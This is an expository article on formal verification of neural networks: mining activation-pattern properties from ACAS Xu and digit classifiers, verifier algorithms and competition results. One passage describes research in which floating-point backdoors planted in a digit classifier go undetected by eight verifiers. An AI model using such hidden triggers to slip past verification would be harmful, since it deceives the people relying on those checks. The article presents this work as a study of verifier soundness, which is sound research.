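# Mining and extracting provable properties from trained neural networks

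## Proving facts about a network that came without a specification

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Verification makes a claim about every input in a stated set, even an infinite one, whereas testing checks only a finite number of inputs. Its techniques come from formal methods, an older field in which engineers prove that software and hardware meet written requirements.

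A proof needs a statement to prove, and trained networks seldom come with one. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a classifier that labels pictures of animals. Presumably it is correct when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but formal methods need that requirement in mathematical form. Anyone who could define exactly which pixel grids show a dog would probably not need the network. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the problem to a "lack of intent" in the design, because the network learns from examples, often without high-level requirements. Conventional software has a milder form of this problem. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of ways to learn requirements from examples of good and bad system behaviour, describes the shortage of usable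 specifications as a major bottleneck for the whole field. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists this bottleneck first among its research challenges.

Some networks do have specifications. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is a set of networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. According to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the engineers who designed the avoidance software wrote nine properties for it. Under one of them, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and closing. Such a rule is easy to state because the inputs are physical measurements such as distance and angle. For images and text, researchers mostly fall back on local robustness, the requirement that small changes to a given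 input produce only small changes in the output. They can state this requirement without saying what the input means. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) finds that research has concentrated on robustness and neglected richer properties. But robustness is a weak requirement, because a network that labels a dog as a cat still satisfies it if small changes to the pixels don't change the label.

The alternative is to start from the finished network, look for regularities in what it computes, state them precisely and try to prove them.

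### ReLU networks and their linear pieces

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The final layer computes weighted sums without applying ReLU. In a classifier, each output is the score of one class, and the answer is usually the class with the highest score.

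Gopinath and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs, small enough to evaluate by hand. All its biases are zero.

| Layer | Formulas | Values at the input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer 1 | a = ReLU(x1 − x2), b = ReLU(x1 + x2) | a = ReLU(2) = 2, b = ReLU(0) = 0 |
| Hidden layer 2 | c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b) | c = ReLU(1) = 1, d = ReLU(−1) = 0 |
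| Output | y1 = c − d, y2 = d − c | y1 = 1, y2 = −1 |

The network therefore puts (1, −1) in class 1. For this input, neurons a and c have positive outputs and are called *on*, while b and d output zero and are called *off*. A list of which neurons are on and which are off, for all neurons or a chosen subset, is called an *activation pattern*.

The partial pattern "a on, b off" holds on a wedge of the input plane, since a is on exactly when x1 − x2 > 0 and b is off exactly when x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Everywhere in that wedge b = 0, so c = 0.5(x1 − x2), which is positive, and d = 0. The outputs are y1 = 0.5(x1 − x2) and y2 = −0.5(x1 − x2). The wedge is a *linear region*, a set of inputs on which the network computes one fixed linear formula. Every ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions. Once the state of each neuron is fixed, each ReLU either passes its sum through or outputs zero,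 so the network computes a chain of linear steps over a region with flat sides.

Since x1 − x2 is positive throughout the wedge, y1 is larger than y2 there. The calculation therefore also proves that if a is on and b is off, then the network predicts class 1. The "if" part of this rule is the *precondition*, which may concern the input or a hidden layer, and the "then" part is the *postcondition*, which concerns the output. The rule came from the weights, without anyone specifying it beforehand, and it holds for infinitely many inputs.

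### What a verifier takes in and returns

For a network of realistic size, a program has to do this work. A verifier receives a network f, a precondition P, a postcondition Q and usually a time limit, and must determine whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x. It searches for a counterexample, an x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q, and returns "proved", a counterexample, or "unknown". A verifier is *sound* if it never calls a false statement proved, and *complete* if it always settles the question given enough time.

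The obvious complete method is to check every combination of on and off neurons. Once the states are fixed, the question becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. But n neurons give up to 2^n combinations, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made the approach workable on those networks by postponing the case splits. Its solver allows a neuron's input and output to violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only where repair fails, so many neurons never need splitting.

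Bound-propagation methods avoid case splits by pushing a range of values through the network layer by layer, which is fast but can lose information. Suppose we want to show that the small network predicts class 1 whenever each input coordinate is within 0.8 of the corresponding coordinate of (1, −1). Over that square, a lies between 0.4 and 3.6, and b between 0 and 1.6. The sum that feeds c is 0.5a − 0.2b, so the method computes a lower bound of 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = −0.12. With this bound, c might be zero and the scores might tie, so the method returns "unknown". The claim is actually true, but the bound combines the smallest a with the largest b, and no single input produces both.

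Splitting on b alone makes the bounds tight enough. If b is off, the sum that feeds c is 0.5a, which is at least 0.2. If b is on, the sum is 0.3x1 − 0.7x2, which is also at least 0.2 over the square. Neuron d stays off in both cases, so one split proves the claim without checking all sixteen patterns. This method is called branch and bound. It starts with bounds that are quick to compute and splits into cases only where they are too loose. The strongest current verifiers use it with more refined bounds that track linear relations between neurons, and they run much of the work on graphics processors.

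No technique of this kind removes the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in a large class of search problems and that nobody has found an efficient general method for solving it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, a group of three conditions, has at least one condition met. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) equals 1 when at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 when all are 0; a negated variable enters as 1 − x. The sum of these outputs over all clauses equals the number of clauses only when the assignment solves the puzzle.

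Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and the component of the original proof that should have excluded these values accepts them all. Sälzer and Lange replace it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. With this correction, a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle fast. The problem remains hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. It stops being hard if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, since the number of activation patterns to try is then also limited.

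Verification tools do better in practice than the worst case suggests, within limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. However, the problems suit the tools. For example, the vision transformers have two or three layers, at most 76,000 parameters and about 60% accuracy, because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. A separate trial tested α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained in ways meant to make such proofs easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it ran out of time on 2,994 questions overall and on 14% of the questions about the worst network.

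Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a counterexample without supplying it. The winner had 1 such failure, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an early prototype had 955. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a "proved" answer is harder because the tool must also output a proof that an independent checker can verify, which the organisers name as a longer-term goal.

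### Proposing, proving and refining

A verifier can only check properties it is given, so when a network has no specification, researchers run the verifier in a loop with a method that proposes candidate properties. The method may use data, running the network on many inputs, recording which neurons are active, and looking for patterns that always accompany the same output. Candidates may also come from the weights, as the wedge above did. The verifier then tries to prove each candidate. If it returns a counterexample, the precondition was too broad, and the next candidate has to exclude that input.

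We can trace one turn of the loop on the small network. Suppose we have run it on (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). In all three cases a is on and the prediction is class 1, which suggests the rule "if a is on, then class 1". The rule fails at (4, 3), where a = 1 and b = 7, so c = 0 and d = 0.2, and the scores are −0.2 and 0.2. Neuron a is on, but the prediction is class 2. Since b is also on there, a natural repair is to add the condition that b is off, which gives the rule already proved.

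The repaired rule covers fewer inputs. The input (1, 0) also belongs to class 1, but b is on there, so the rule no longer covers it. Researchers measure coverage by a rule's *support*, the number of inputs in a dataset that satisfy its precondition. Here the support has dropped from three to two. Refinement taken far enough always produces a rule that is true but too narrow to be useful. Gopinath and colleagues point out that a precondition fixing every neuron to its state at one particular input may hold only for that input and a few close neighbours. They therefore look for *minimal* patterns, from which no neuron can be dropped without making the rule false.

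Counterexamples suggest where to look for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a slight change pushes into the wrong class. Each counterexample shares the candidate's activation pattern with inputs of one class but receives a different label. If the verifier runs out of time, the candidate remains a conjecture. One can still test how often it holds on fresh data, but the difference between testing and proof matters most where inputs are rare or chosen to cause errors.

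### What the proof covers

A proved property describes what the network computes, which may not be what it should compute. The derivation for the small network didn't depend on what class 1 stands for. If the designers had wanted class 2 in that wedge, the rule would still be true, but it would describe a fault exactly. Verifying a network against a requirement written in advance can expose an error, because the network may fail to meet the requirement. A mined property is chosen because the network satisfies it, so someone who understands the task has to judge afterwards whether the property is desirable.

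The claim also covers only the stated region, which may not match the inputs that occur in use. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that those inputs usually form a small part of the input space that has no precise mathematical definition. Specifications approximate this part, most often with small neighbourhoods around known examples, and may also include meaningless points. For example, if a network encodes "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0, a verifier that works over the whole interval from 0 to 1 must also account for values such as 0.97, and may report a counterexample there that no real input could produce.

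The network as a mathematical object also differs from the program that runs. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0 because the format cannot represent 2^24 + 1; in 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. The result can also depend on the order in which terms are added, and parallel hardware may change that order from one run to the next. Verifiers read networks in ONNX, an exchange format that engineers also use for deployment, but sharing a format does not remove this difference. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the current standard for writing properties, notes that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute.

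Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how far the two can diverge. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The result depends on the precision or the order of addition used by the machine running the network, and one of the two possible values makes the network give wrong answers. Accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. With a trigger that depends on the order of addition, the same network running in PyTorch on a graphics processor scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

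The group then gave its altered networks to eight published verifiers, including β-CROWN, which the 2026 competition winner builds on. None detected the precision trigger or the hardest of the three order triggers. These are planted backdoors, and the hardest one did not fire in any of the eight computing environments the group tried. The experiment shows that a "proved" answer can be false of the running program, but not how often this happens to a network nobody has tampered with. Small discrepancies are common enough that the VNN-COMP organisers do not penalise a counterexample whose output misses the required bound by up to 0.0001 in their reference software.

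Szász and colleagues do not propose a fix, but they expect that a sound method will have to assume a fixed environment and follow its precision and order of operations exactly. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) found a case where the order does not matter. They studied networks whose weights a language model had written from a plain-language specification, without any training. Those weights are mostly small integers or short binary fractions, so every intermediate sum fits into 32 bits without rounding, and a proof about the network in exact arithmetic also holds for the network as it runs. This is no longer true under hardware settings that silently lower the precision. Training rarely produces such weights. For the general case, the same paper gives a bound on the accumulated rounding error. If the winning score leads by more than that bound, the decision is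 the same in every order of addition. A mined property that holds with such a margin is safer to rely on in deployment than one that barely holds.

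## Rules mined from an aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration. It takes sensor data about its own aircraft and a nearby intruder and advises one of five actions: clear of conflict (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn changes it by 3. The original design looked up a score for each advisory in a table. Katz and colleagues put the table at more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about storing it on certified avionics hardware, so engineers trained neural networks to approximate it. The 45 networks take up less than 3 MB in total, and they did as well as the table in the simulations reported in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision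 Avoidance Systems* (2018).

Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies
- ψ, the direction in which the intruder is flying
- the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second (two inputs)

Both angles are measured in radians, counter-clockwise from the aircraft's own heading, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) select the network, giving 45 combinations. Network 1,1 handles the case where the previous advisory was clear of conflict and no vertical separation remains. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs, and the output with the lowest score determines the advisory.

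These networks have some written requirements, but people had to think of them and interpret the results. Katz and colleagues checked that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but they later accepted this behaviour because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. Checking another property revealed an input on which a network disagreed with the table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and retraining was meant to remove it. ACAS Xu is a good place to try out mined properties because researchers can compare them with written ones and ask experts about them. Researchers have also used the networks to test other methods, such as merging neurons to get a smaller network that is easier to verify.

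Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, who devised the four-neuron example in the previous section, applied their 2019 method, now called Prophecy, to network 1,1. Gopinath (2021), in *Understanding and Verifying Neural Networks*, describes it as part of NASA's SafeDNN project, which researches ways to make systems that contain deep networks safe, robust and interpretable.

### Input properties and layer properties

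A Prophecy rule has an activation pattern as its precondition and usually a predicted class as its postcondition. In an *input property*, the pattern must be closed, meaning that if it fixes a neuron's state, it also fixes the state of every earlier neuron that feeds into that neuron. The inputs that satisfy a closed pattern provably form a convex region, so the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

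The proof works through the network layer by layer. For an input x, a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b is on if w·x + b > 0 and off if w·x + b ≤ 0, so fixing its state imposes a linear inequality on x. A closed pattern that includes a second-layer neuron also fixes every first-layer neuron feeding into it. The sum that the second-layer neuron receives is then a linear formula in x, so its state adds another linear inequality. The same argument applies to every later layer. The region is therefore the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Such a set is always convex, and linear programming can search it quickly.

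In the small network, a = ReLU(x1 − x2), b = ReLU(x1 + x2), c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b). The pattern "a on, b off" is closed because only the input feeds into a and b. Its convex region is the wedge from the previous section, so the rule proved there can be written as the input property "if x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then the class is 1".

Without closure, the region may not be convex. For example, the pattern "c off" fixes a second-layer neuron but leaves a and b unconstrained. It holds at (4, 3), where 0.5a − 0.2b = −0.9, and at (−4, −4), where a and b are both zero. Halfway between them, at (0, −0.5), a is 0.5 and b is 0, so c is on, with a value of 0.25.

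A *layer property* constrains neurons in one hidden layer to an on/off pattern and leaves the earlier layers free. Each combination of earlier states compatible with the pattern gives one convex region, and the property covers the union of these regions. For example, "c off" covers three regions: one with a and b both off, one with only b on, and part of the region where both are on.

This kind of rule covers more inputs. On the small network, "c on" by itself implies class 1. If c is on, then 0.5a > 0.2b, so −0.5a + 0.1b is less than −0.1b, which is never positive. Neuron d is therefore off, and class 1 wins with a score of c against −c. This rule covers the input (1, 0), which "a on, b off" does not cover. The drawback is that a union of many regions is hard to describe in terms of distances and angles.

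### Two ways to find the patterns

The first algorithm starts from a single input and the full list of its neuron states, then removes conditions as long as the rule still holds, calling the solver, Reluplex, at every step. It first frees whole layers, starting with the last. When freeing a layer breaks the rule, the algorithm restores that layer and tries to free its neurons one by one. All earlier layers stay fixed, so the pattern remains closed. For the input (1, −1) on the small network, the calls are as follows.

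| Pattern | Does it guarantee class 1? |
|---|---|
| a on, b off, c on, d off | Yes |
| a on, b off | Yes, so the second layer is unnecessary |
| No conditions | No: (0, 1) is in class 2 |
| b off | No: at (−1, 0) every neuron is off and the scores tie |
| a on | No: (4, 3) is in class 2 |

The final pattern is "a on, b off", and neither condition can be removed. Sometimes even the full list of on/off states doesn't guarantee the class, because a class boundary runs through the linear region. The algorithm then adds the condition that the network's output is the desired class. Within the linear region, this condition is a set of linear inequalities, so the resulting region is still convex, and the rule is true by construction.

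The number of solver calls is at most the number of layers plus the size of the widest layer, which is fewer than sixty for network 1,1, but a single call on that network can take hours.

The second algorithm therefore learns from data first and calls the solver only at the end. It runs the network on many inputs, records which neurons in a chosen layer are on, and trains a decision tree to predict the class from these records. Each test in the tree checks whether a certain neuron is on, so each path from the first test to a prediction is an activation pattern. The algorithm discards any path that gives the wrong class for even one of the recorded inputs, ranks the rest by support, and passes them to the solver.

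Suppose the small network is given five inputs. At (0, −1) and (1, −1), a is on, b is off and the class is 1. At (1, 0) and (4, 3), both neurons are on, but the first input is in class 1 and the second in class 2. At (0, 1), only b is on and the class is 2. The team's example tree tests a and then b, which yields the rule "a on, b off" directly. A tree that tested b first would stop at "b off", since both inputs with b off are in class 1. None of the five inputs violates that shorter rule, but the solver would find an exception, such as the tie at (−1, 0).

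Prophecy repairs a failed candidate by finding other neurons in the same layer that are in the same state for every supporting input. It adds those states to the pattern and tries the proof again. In this example, a is on for both supporting inputs, so the repair produces "a on, b off" and the proof succeeds. The repair never lowers the support, because all the supporting inputs already satisfy the new conditions, but it does exclude inputs outside the dataset. If the second attempt fails too, the algorithm fixes the whole layer to its state at one supporting input, which can remove most of the support. If that also fails, it drops the candidate. The team also considered adding the counterexamples to the data and growing a new tree, but this could take too many solver calls.

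Users of the 2019 prototype had to edit the code for each kind of rule, process the rules by hand and start the solver separately. A later tool, *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), automates these steps.

### What came out of network 1,1

The team had 384,221 inputs with known advisories. Tree learning took an average of 45 seconds per layer and 4.5 minutes in total. They report 25 layer patterns, but 25 is the number of rows in a table with one row for each advisory in each of five layers. The rows add up to 44,971 patterns. The next table compares the patterns for the clear-of-conflict advisory with the best ones for turns.

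| Hidden layer | Patterns for clear of conflict | Largest support, clear of conflict | Largest support, any turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 32,384 | 437 |
| 2 | 1,924 | 51,709 | 1,410 |
| 3 | 3,923 | 26,134 | 945 |
| 4 | 1,554 | 25,489 | 2,138 |
| 5 | 834 | 109,147 | 2,133 |

The best pattern for clear of conflict covers more than a quarter of the dataset, while no pattern for a turn covers as much as 1%. For weak left at layer 5, the trees needed 776 patterns to cover 3,742 inputs, or about five inputs per pattern. The method therefore summarises the network well when the aircraft doesn't need to manoeuvre and poorly when it does, which is when an error is likely to matter most.

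The team describes verifying only one layer pattern, the largest. The paper gives its support as 109,417 in the text and 109,147 in the table. The pattern failed verification as mined, but after two refinements Reluplex proved a stronger version within five minutes. The team reports support only for the original pattern. The proved version has the same support if the successful refinement was of the first kind, but its support may be far smaller if that refinement fixed the whole layer to match one input.

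To find input properties, they then took the states of all neurons up to layer 5 for inputs that satisfied the layer 5 pattern, and extracted distinct patterns corresponding to 5,532 inputs. This gave 3,600 candidate properties, each describing an explicit convex region. Reluplex proved all of them, averaging about a minute each, or some 60 hours of solver time in total. These properties are the study's most solid result, but they cover only a small part of one layer rule, since the 5,532 inputs are about 5% of those behind the layer pattern.

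"Proved" needs qualifying here too, because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues say that their checks on accumulated rounding error raise confidence but don't guarantee soundness.

### Splitting a proof at a hidden layer

Layer patterns can also help prove requirements written in advance. Suppose the requirement is that every input in a region A gets the output B. If every input in A satisfies a layer pattern σ, and σ guarantees B, then the requirement holds. Proving that inputs in A satisfy σ involves only the layers up to σ. The proof that σ guarantees B does not depend on A, so it can be reused for any other requirement with output B. Logicians call an intermediate condition like σ an interpolant.

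The team tried this on three requirements, all of which say the network must advise clear of conflict. In the first, the intruder is 36,000 to 60,760 feet away, on the left, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, and both aircraft are fast. All 195 inputs in the dataset from this region satisfied the large layer 5 pattern. To prove that the pattern guarantees clear of conflict, the team had to strengthen it until it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The proof then took five minutes, and proving that the whole region satisfies the strengthened pattern took another two. Without the split, Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove the same requirement, so the split proof was 24 minutes faster, not counting the time spent learning the trees. The second half of the proof also shows that 48 of the 50 neurons in layer 5 never change state in this region.

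The other two regions are larger. The second requirement covers intruders at any speed that are 12,000 to 62,000 feet away and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, except those within 0.7 radians (40 degrees) of straight ahead. The third covers intruders more than about 55,948 feet away in any direction, when the aircraft is very fast and the intruder very slow. Katz and colleagues had used this region too, but for weaker claims, for example that the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold.

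No single layer pattern covered all of either region. The best pattern, again at layer 5, covered 5,276 of the 7,618 dataset inputs in the second region and 256 of the 441 in the third. The team therefore replaced the two-step proof with a proof by cases. For each covered input, they recorded the states of all neurons up to layer 5, then used Reluplex to check whether the output was always clear of conflict for the inputs in A that produce those states. These checks ran in parallel and finished within an hour for the second requirement and six minutes for the third.

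The team still had to check the rest of A. To make this remainder simple to describe, they computed a box inside each region already checked, then split the part of A outside the boxes into pieces and checked them in parallel. The pieces may overlap the regions already checked, but they leave no gaps because each box lies inside its region. The longest job took 2 hours 10 minutes for the second requirement and 1 hour 30 minutes for the third. Without the split, Reluplex took five hours on the third and had not finished the second after twelve hours.

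These figures are weaker evidence than the drop from 31 minutes to 7. For the harder requirements, the team never proved that A satisfies a layer pattern, and used the pattern only to choose where to divide the problem. They report how long the jobs ran but not what each one returned. If all of them returned "proved", both requirements hold. They also compare the longest of many parallel jobs with a single run, without giving the total computing time. The second requirement holds regardless, because Katz and colleagues had already proved it on the same network in one direct run of 180,288 seconds, or about 50 hours.

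### Boxes, and what the experts confirmed

A list of inequalities in five variables defines a convex region but is hard to read. The team therefore looked for an *under-approximation box* inside each input property, which gives every input its own lower and upper limit. Linear programming finds a box by maximising the sum of its widths while requiring every corner to satisfy all the inequalities. If the input property has been proved, the network gives the same advisory for every input in the box.

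The program also keeps each limit within the range of values found among the supporting inputs. On the small network, the inputs supporting "a on, b off" were (0, −1) and (1, −1), so x1 can range from 0 to 1 but x2 must equal −1. The worst corner is acceptable, and the "box" is a line segment. On the aircraft network, 18 of the 20 boxes listed in an appendix also fix at least one input at a single value, most often ψ = −3.14, presumably because the dataset sampled that angle at a few fixed values. A real intruder will almost never fly at exactly the listed angle, so such a box by itself covers almost none of the situations an aircraft will meet. The convex region around it may cover more.

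According to the team, the boxes helped to bring out novel properties of the network, which domain experts validated. They give two examples. In the first, the advisory is clear of conflict when all of the following hold:

- the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away
- θ is between 1.684 and 2.5133
- ψ = −2.83
- the aircraft's own speed is between 414.3 and 506.86
- the intruder's speed is 300

The intruder is therefore five to six nautical miles away, to the left and somewhat behind, and flying in almost the opposite direction. Any other advice from the network would be surprising.

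The second example is a rule for strong left at a distance of 499 feet. As printed, it requires −0.314 ≤ θ ≤ −3.14, which no number satisfies. The error remains in the revised paper, which cites its 2019 conference version. With the limits swapped, the rule makes sense, because an aircraft with an intruder very close on its right should turn hard left. But the swap is a guess that only the original data could confirm.

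A third property came from a different technique. The team started with one input that satisfied a layer 2 pattern for clear of conflict, then let its values vary, one at a time, for as long as the pattern was still guaranteed to hold. They found that neither aircraft's speed matters when the distance is 48,608 feet, θ = −3.14 and ψ = −2.83. The experts confirmed this as "a valid and novel property". The intruder is eight nautical miles directly behind and flying almost the opposite way, so the aircraft move apart at any speed. Whether the network is certain to respect this property depends on the layer 2 pattern, for which the team reports no proof.

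The status of the boxes is uncertain for a similar reason. Some came from the 3,600 proved properties, and others from patterns with high support that Reluplex had failed to prove within 12 hours. The team does not say which kind the two published examples are. An expert can judge that clear of conflict is the right advice throughout a box, but only a proof can establish that the network gives this advice for every input in it.

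The 20 boxes in the appendix all come from proved patterns, but 15 of them lie entirely inside the region of the second requirement above. Katz and colleagues had proved two years earlier that the same network's output throughout that region is "clear of conflict". Most of the list therefore restates parts of a known result, though the team does not present each box as a discovery.

One of the remaining five looks wrong. Its printed range for θ, −3.13 to 1.14, includes an intruder straight ahead, and its ψ of −3.14 means that this intruder is flying directly towards the aircraft. At the box's shortest distance, 20,134 feet, and a closing speed of at least 1,021 feet per second, the two would collide in under 20 seconds. Yet the listed advisory is "clear of conflict". The 1.14 may be missing a minus sign. If the range is correct, the proof has exposed a serious fault in the network. Running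 the network on one head-on input from the box could show that the range is misprinted.

It is hard to say how much the expert review adds, because the team describes no protocol for it and does not report who the experts were, how many properties they saw, what they compared them with, or whether they rejected any. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study with two of the same authors, gives somewhat more detail. It grouped ACAS Xu inputs with the same correct advisory into clusters and used Reluplex to look for points inside a cluster where the network advised something else. It found such points in six of the 40 densest clusters. The network's developers then specified that a genuine error should share its ψ and both speeds with nearby inputs that the network gets right. With this restriction added, the search found no errors in two of the six clusters. The experts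 accepted the errors in the other four as valid, but considered them border cases and not important enough to be interesting.

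## Activation patterns as specifications for digit classifiers

An expert could judge the ACAS Xu rules because the inputs have a physical meaning. Individual pixels don't, so most proofs about image classifiers concern local robustness. These proofs typically cover every image that can be made by changing each pixel of a training image by at most ε, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Researchers call this box-shaped set of images a ball.

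Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, object that such balls are too small to contain any new image. Their main example compares a 1 from the test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the most similar 1 in the training set. The two images differ by as much as 0.53 at a pixel, so a ball around the training image would need that radius to reach the test image. But that ball would also contain an image, only 0.2 away from the training image, that the network classifies as an 8. No verifier can prove a ball that contains a real counterexample. The problem is general, because any two images of the same digit differ by well over 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition, so verified balls around the training images cover 0% of the test images.

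The team instead describes a class by what happens inside the network. Two handwritten 1s may differ in many pixels and still switch most of the same neurons on and off.

### Mining one pattern per class

Here, a *neural activation pattern* is a pair of disjoint sets of neurons (A, D). An input follows the pattern if every neuron in A is on and every neuron in D is off, while all other neurons are free. This is the partial activation pattern of the earlier sections, except that it can include neurons from all layers at once. Each class gets a single pattern, whereas the decision trees of the 2019 work produced thousands.

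The mining algorithm runs the network on all n training images of a class and counts the number of images, c, for which a given neuron is on. With a threshold δ above 0.5, the neuron joins A if c/n ≥ δ and joins D if c/n ≤ 1 − δ. At δ = 1, a neuron enters the pattern only if it has the same state for all the images. A lower δ allows exceptions, so the pattern includes more neurons and fewer inputs satisfy it. The team calls patterns with δ below 1 "relaxed", which is confusing because they are stricter conditions on the input.

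Their toy example, a network with six neurons, shows the effect. Ten training points of one class produce these states:

| States of neurons 1 to 6 | Points |
|---|---|
| on, on, off, off, on, off | 7 |
| off, on, off, off, on, off | 2 |
| on, on, off, off, on, on | 1 |

At δ = 1, the pattern fixes neurons 2 to 5, and all ten points match it. At δ = 0.9, it also fixes neuron 6, which is off for nine points, and nine points match. At δ = 0.8, it also fixes neuron 1, and only seven points match.

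The last step shows that the algorithm departs from the formal definition. Under that definition, a pattern is δ-relaxed if at least a share δ of the class follows the whole pattern, which here would mean eight points. The algorithm instead applies the threshold to each neuron separately. Different points can break the pattern at different neurons, so the share that follows all of it can fall below δ. The team acknowledges that the method is approximate. On MNIST, where a pattern contains hundreds of neurons, the share falls far below δ. The next table totals the counts that Geng and colleagues give for the ten digits.

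| Threshold δ | Test images (of 10,000) that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

### What Marabou proved about the patterns

The team used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and networks from the 2021 competition. Two of these networks classify MNIST digits, one with four layers of 256 neurons and the other with six. Activation patterns suit a solver like Marabou well because it doesn't have to split neurons whose state the pattern already fixes.

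One property they checked is that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. This holds automatically if some neuron must be on for one digit and off for the other; otherwise the solver has to check it. At δ = 1, they could construct an input that follows both patterns in every pair, but at δ = 0.99 they proved that no such input exists for any pair.

A stronger property is that every input following a digit's pattern gets that digit as its label. The team reports a proof of this over the whole space of images only for the digit 1, at δ = 0.99. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern, while the balls cover 0%. The abstract gives 84% as the share of "the data on MNIST", but that figure is for the digit 1 alone, which has the highest coverage of the ten.

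For other digits, they combined the two ideas by considering only inputs that lie in a ball and follow the pattern. They chose seven MNIST images whose balls were known to contain adversarial examples. With patterns at δ = 0.99, all seven passed at a radius of 0.05, and six passed at 0.3. The network still misclassifies the adversarial examples, but they don't follow the pattern, so the claim doesn't cover them.

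The seventh image is a 9, and its failure matters more than the paper suggests. Marabou found an input within 0.3 of it that follows the pattern for 9 but for which the network scores 4 at least as high as 9. So the pattern does not guarantee a 9, and the property proved for digit 1 is false for digit 9 on the same network.

Results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had 2,568 ReLU neurons, and the team checked each of seven images against only one wrong class. At a radius of 0.12 and δ = 0.9, three of the seven passed. The team does not report how many test photographs follow these patterns. On MNIST, fewer than 8% of test images did at a threshold of 0.9.

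Checking whether a test image follows a pattern requires running the network on it, which already reveals the label. The proof adds that every other input with the same pattern gets the same label, so none of them can be an adversarial example. It doesn't establish that the label is right. Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern for 1 serves, to some extent, as a machine-checkable definition of the digit. But they note that images resembling nothing can satisfy such conditions, and the "definition" would change every time someone retrained the network.

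### Removing unnecessary neurons

At δ = 0.99, the pattern for digit 1 fixes 745 of the network's 1,024 neurons. Fixing more neurons than the proof needs excludes inputs for no benefit, so *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for minimal patterns.

Their basic procedure, Coarsen, resembles the first of the 2019 algorithms, but it starts from the pattern of a whole class instead of a single input. It removes the condition on one neuron at a time and restores it if Marabou can no longer prove the claim. One pass over the neurons is enough, because if removing a condition allows a counterexample, removing further conditions will not exclude it.

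The four-neuron network from the first section shows why the order matters. The pattern "a on, b off, c on, d off" guarantees class 1. If we try the neurons in the order a, b, c, d, we can free a and b, must keep c, and can free d, which leaves "c on". In the reverse order, we can free d and c but must keep b and a, which leaves "a on, b off". Both patterns are minimal, but "c on" has one condition instead of two and covers more inputs, so the minimal pattern Coarsen finds may not be the one with the fewest conditions.

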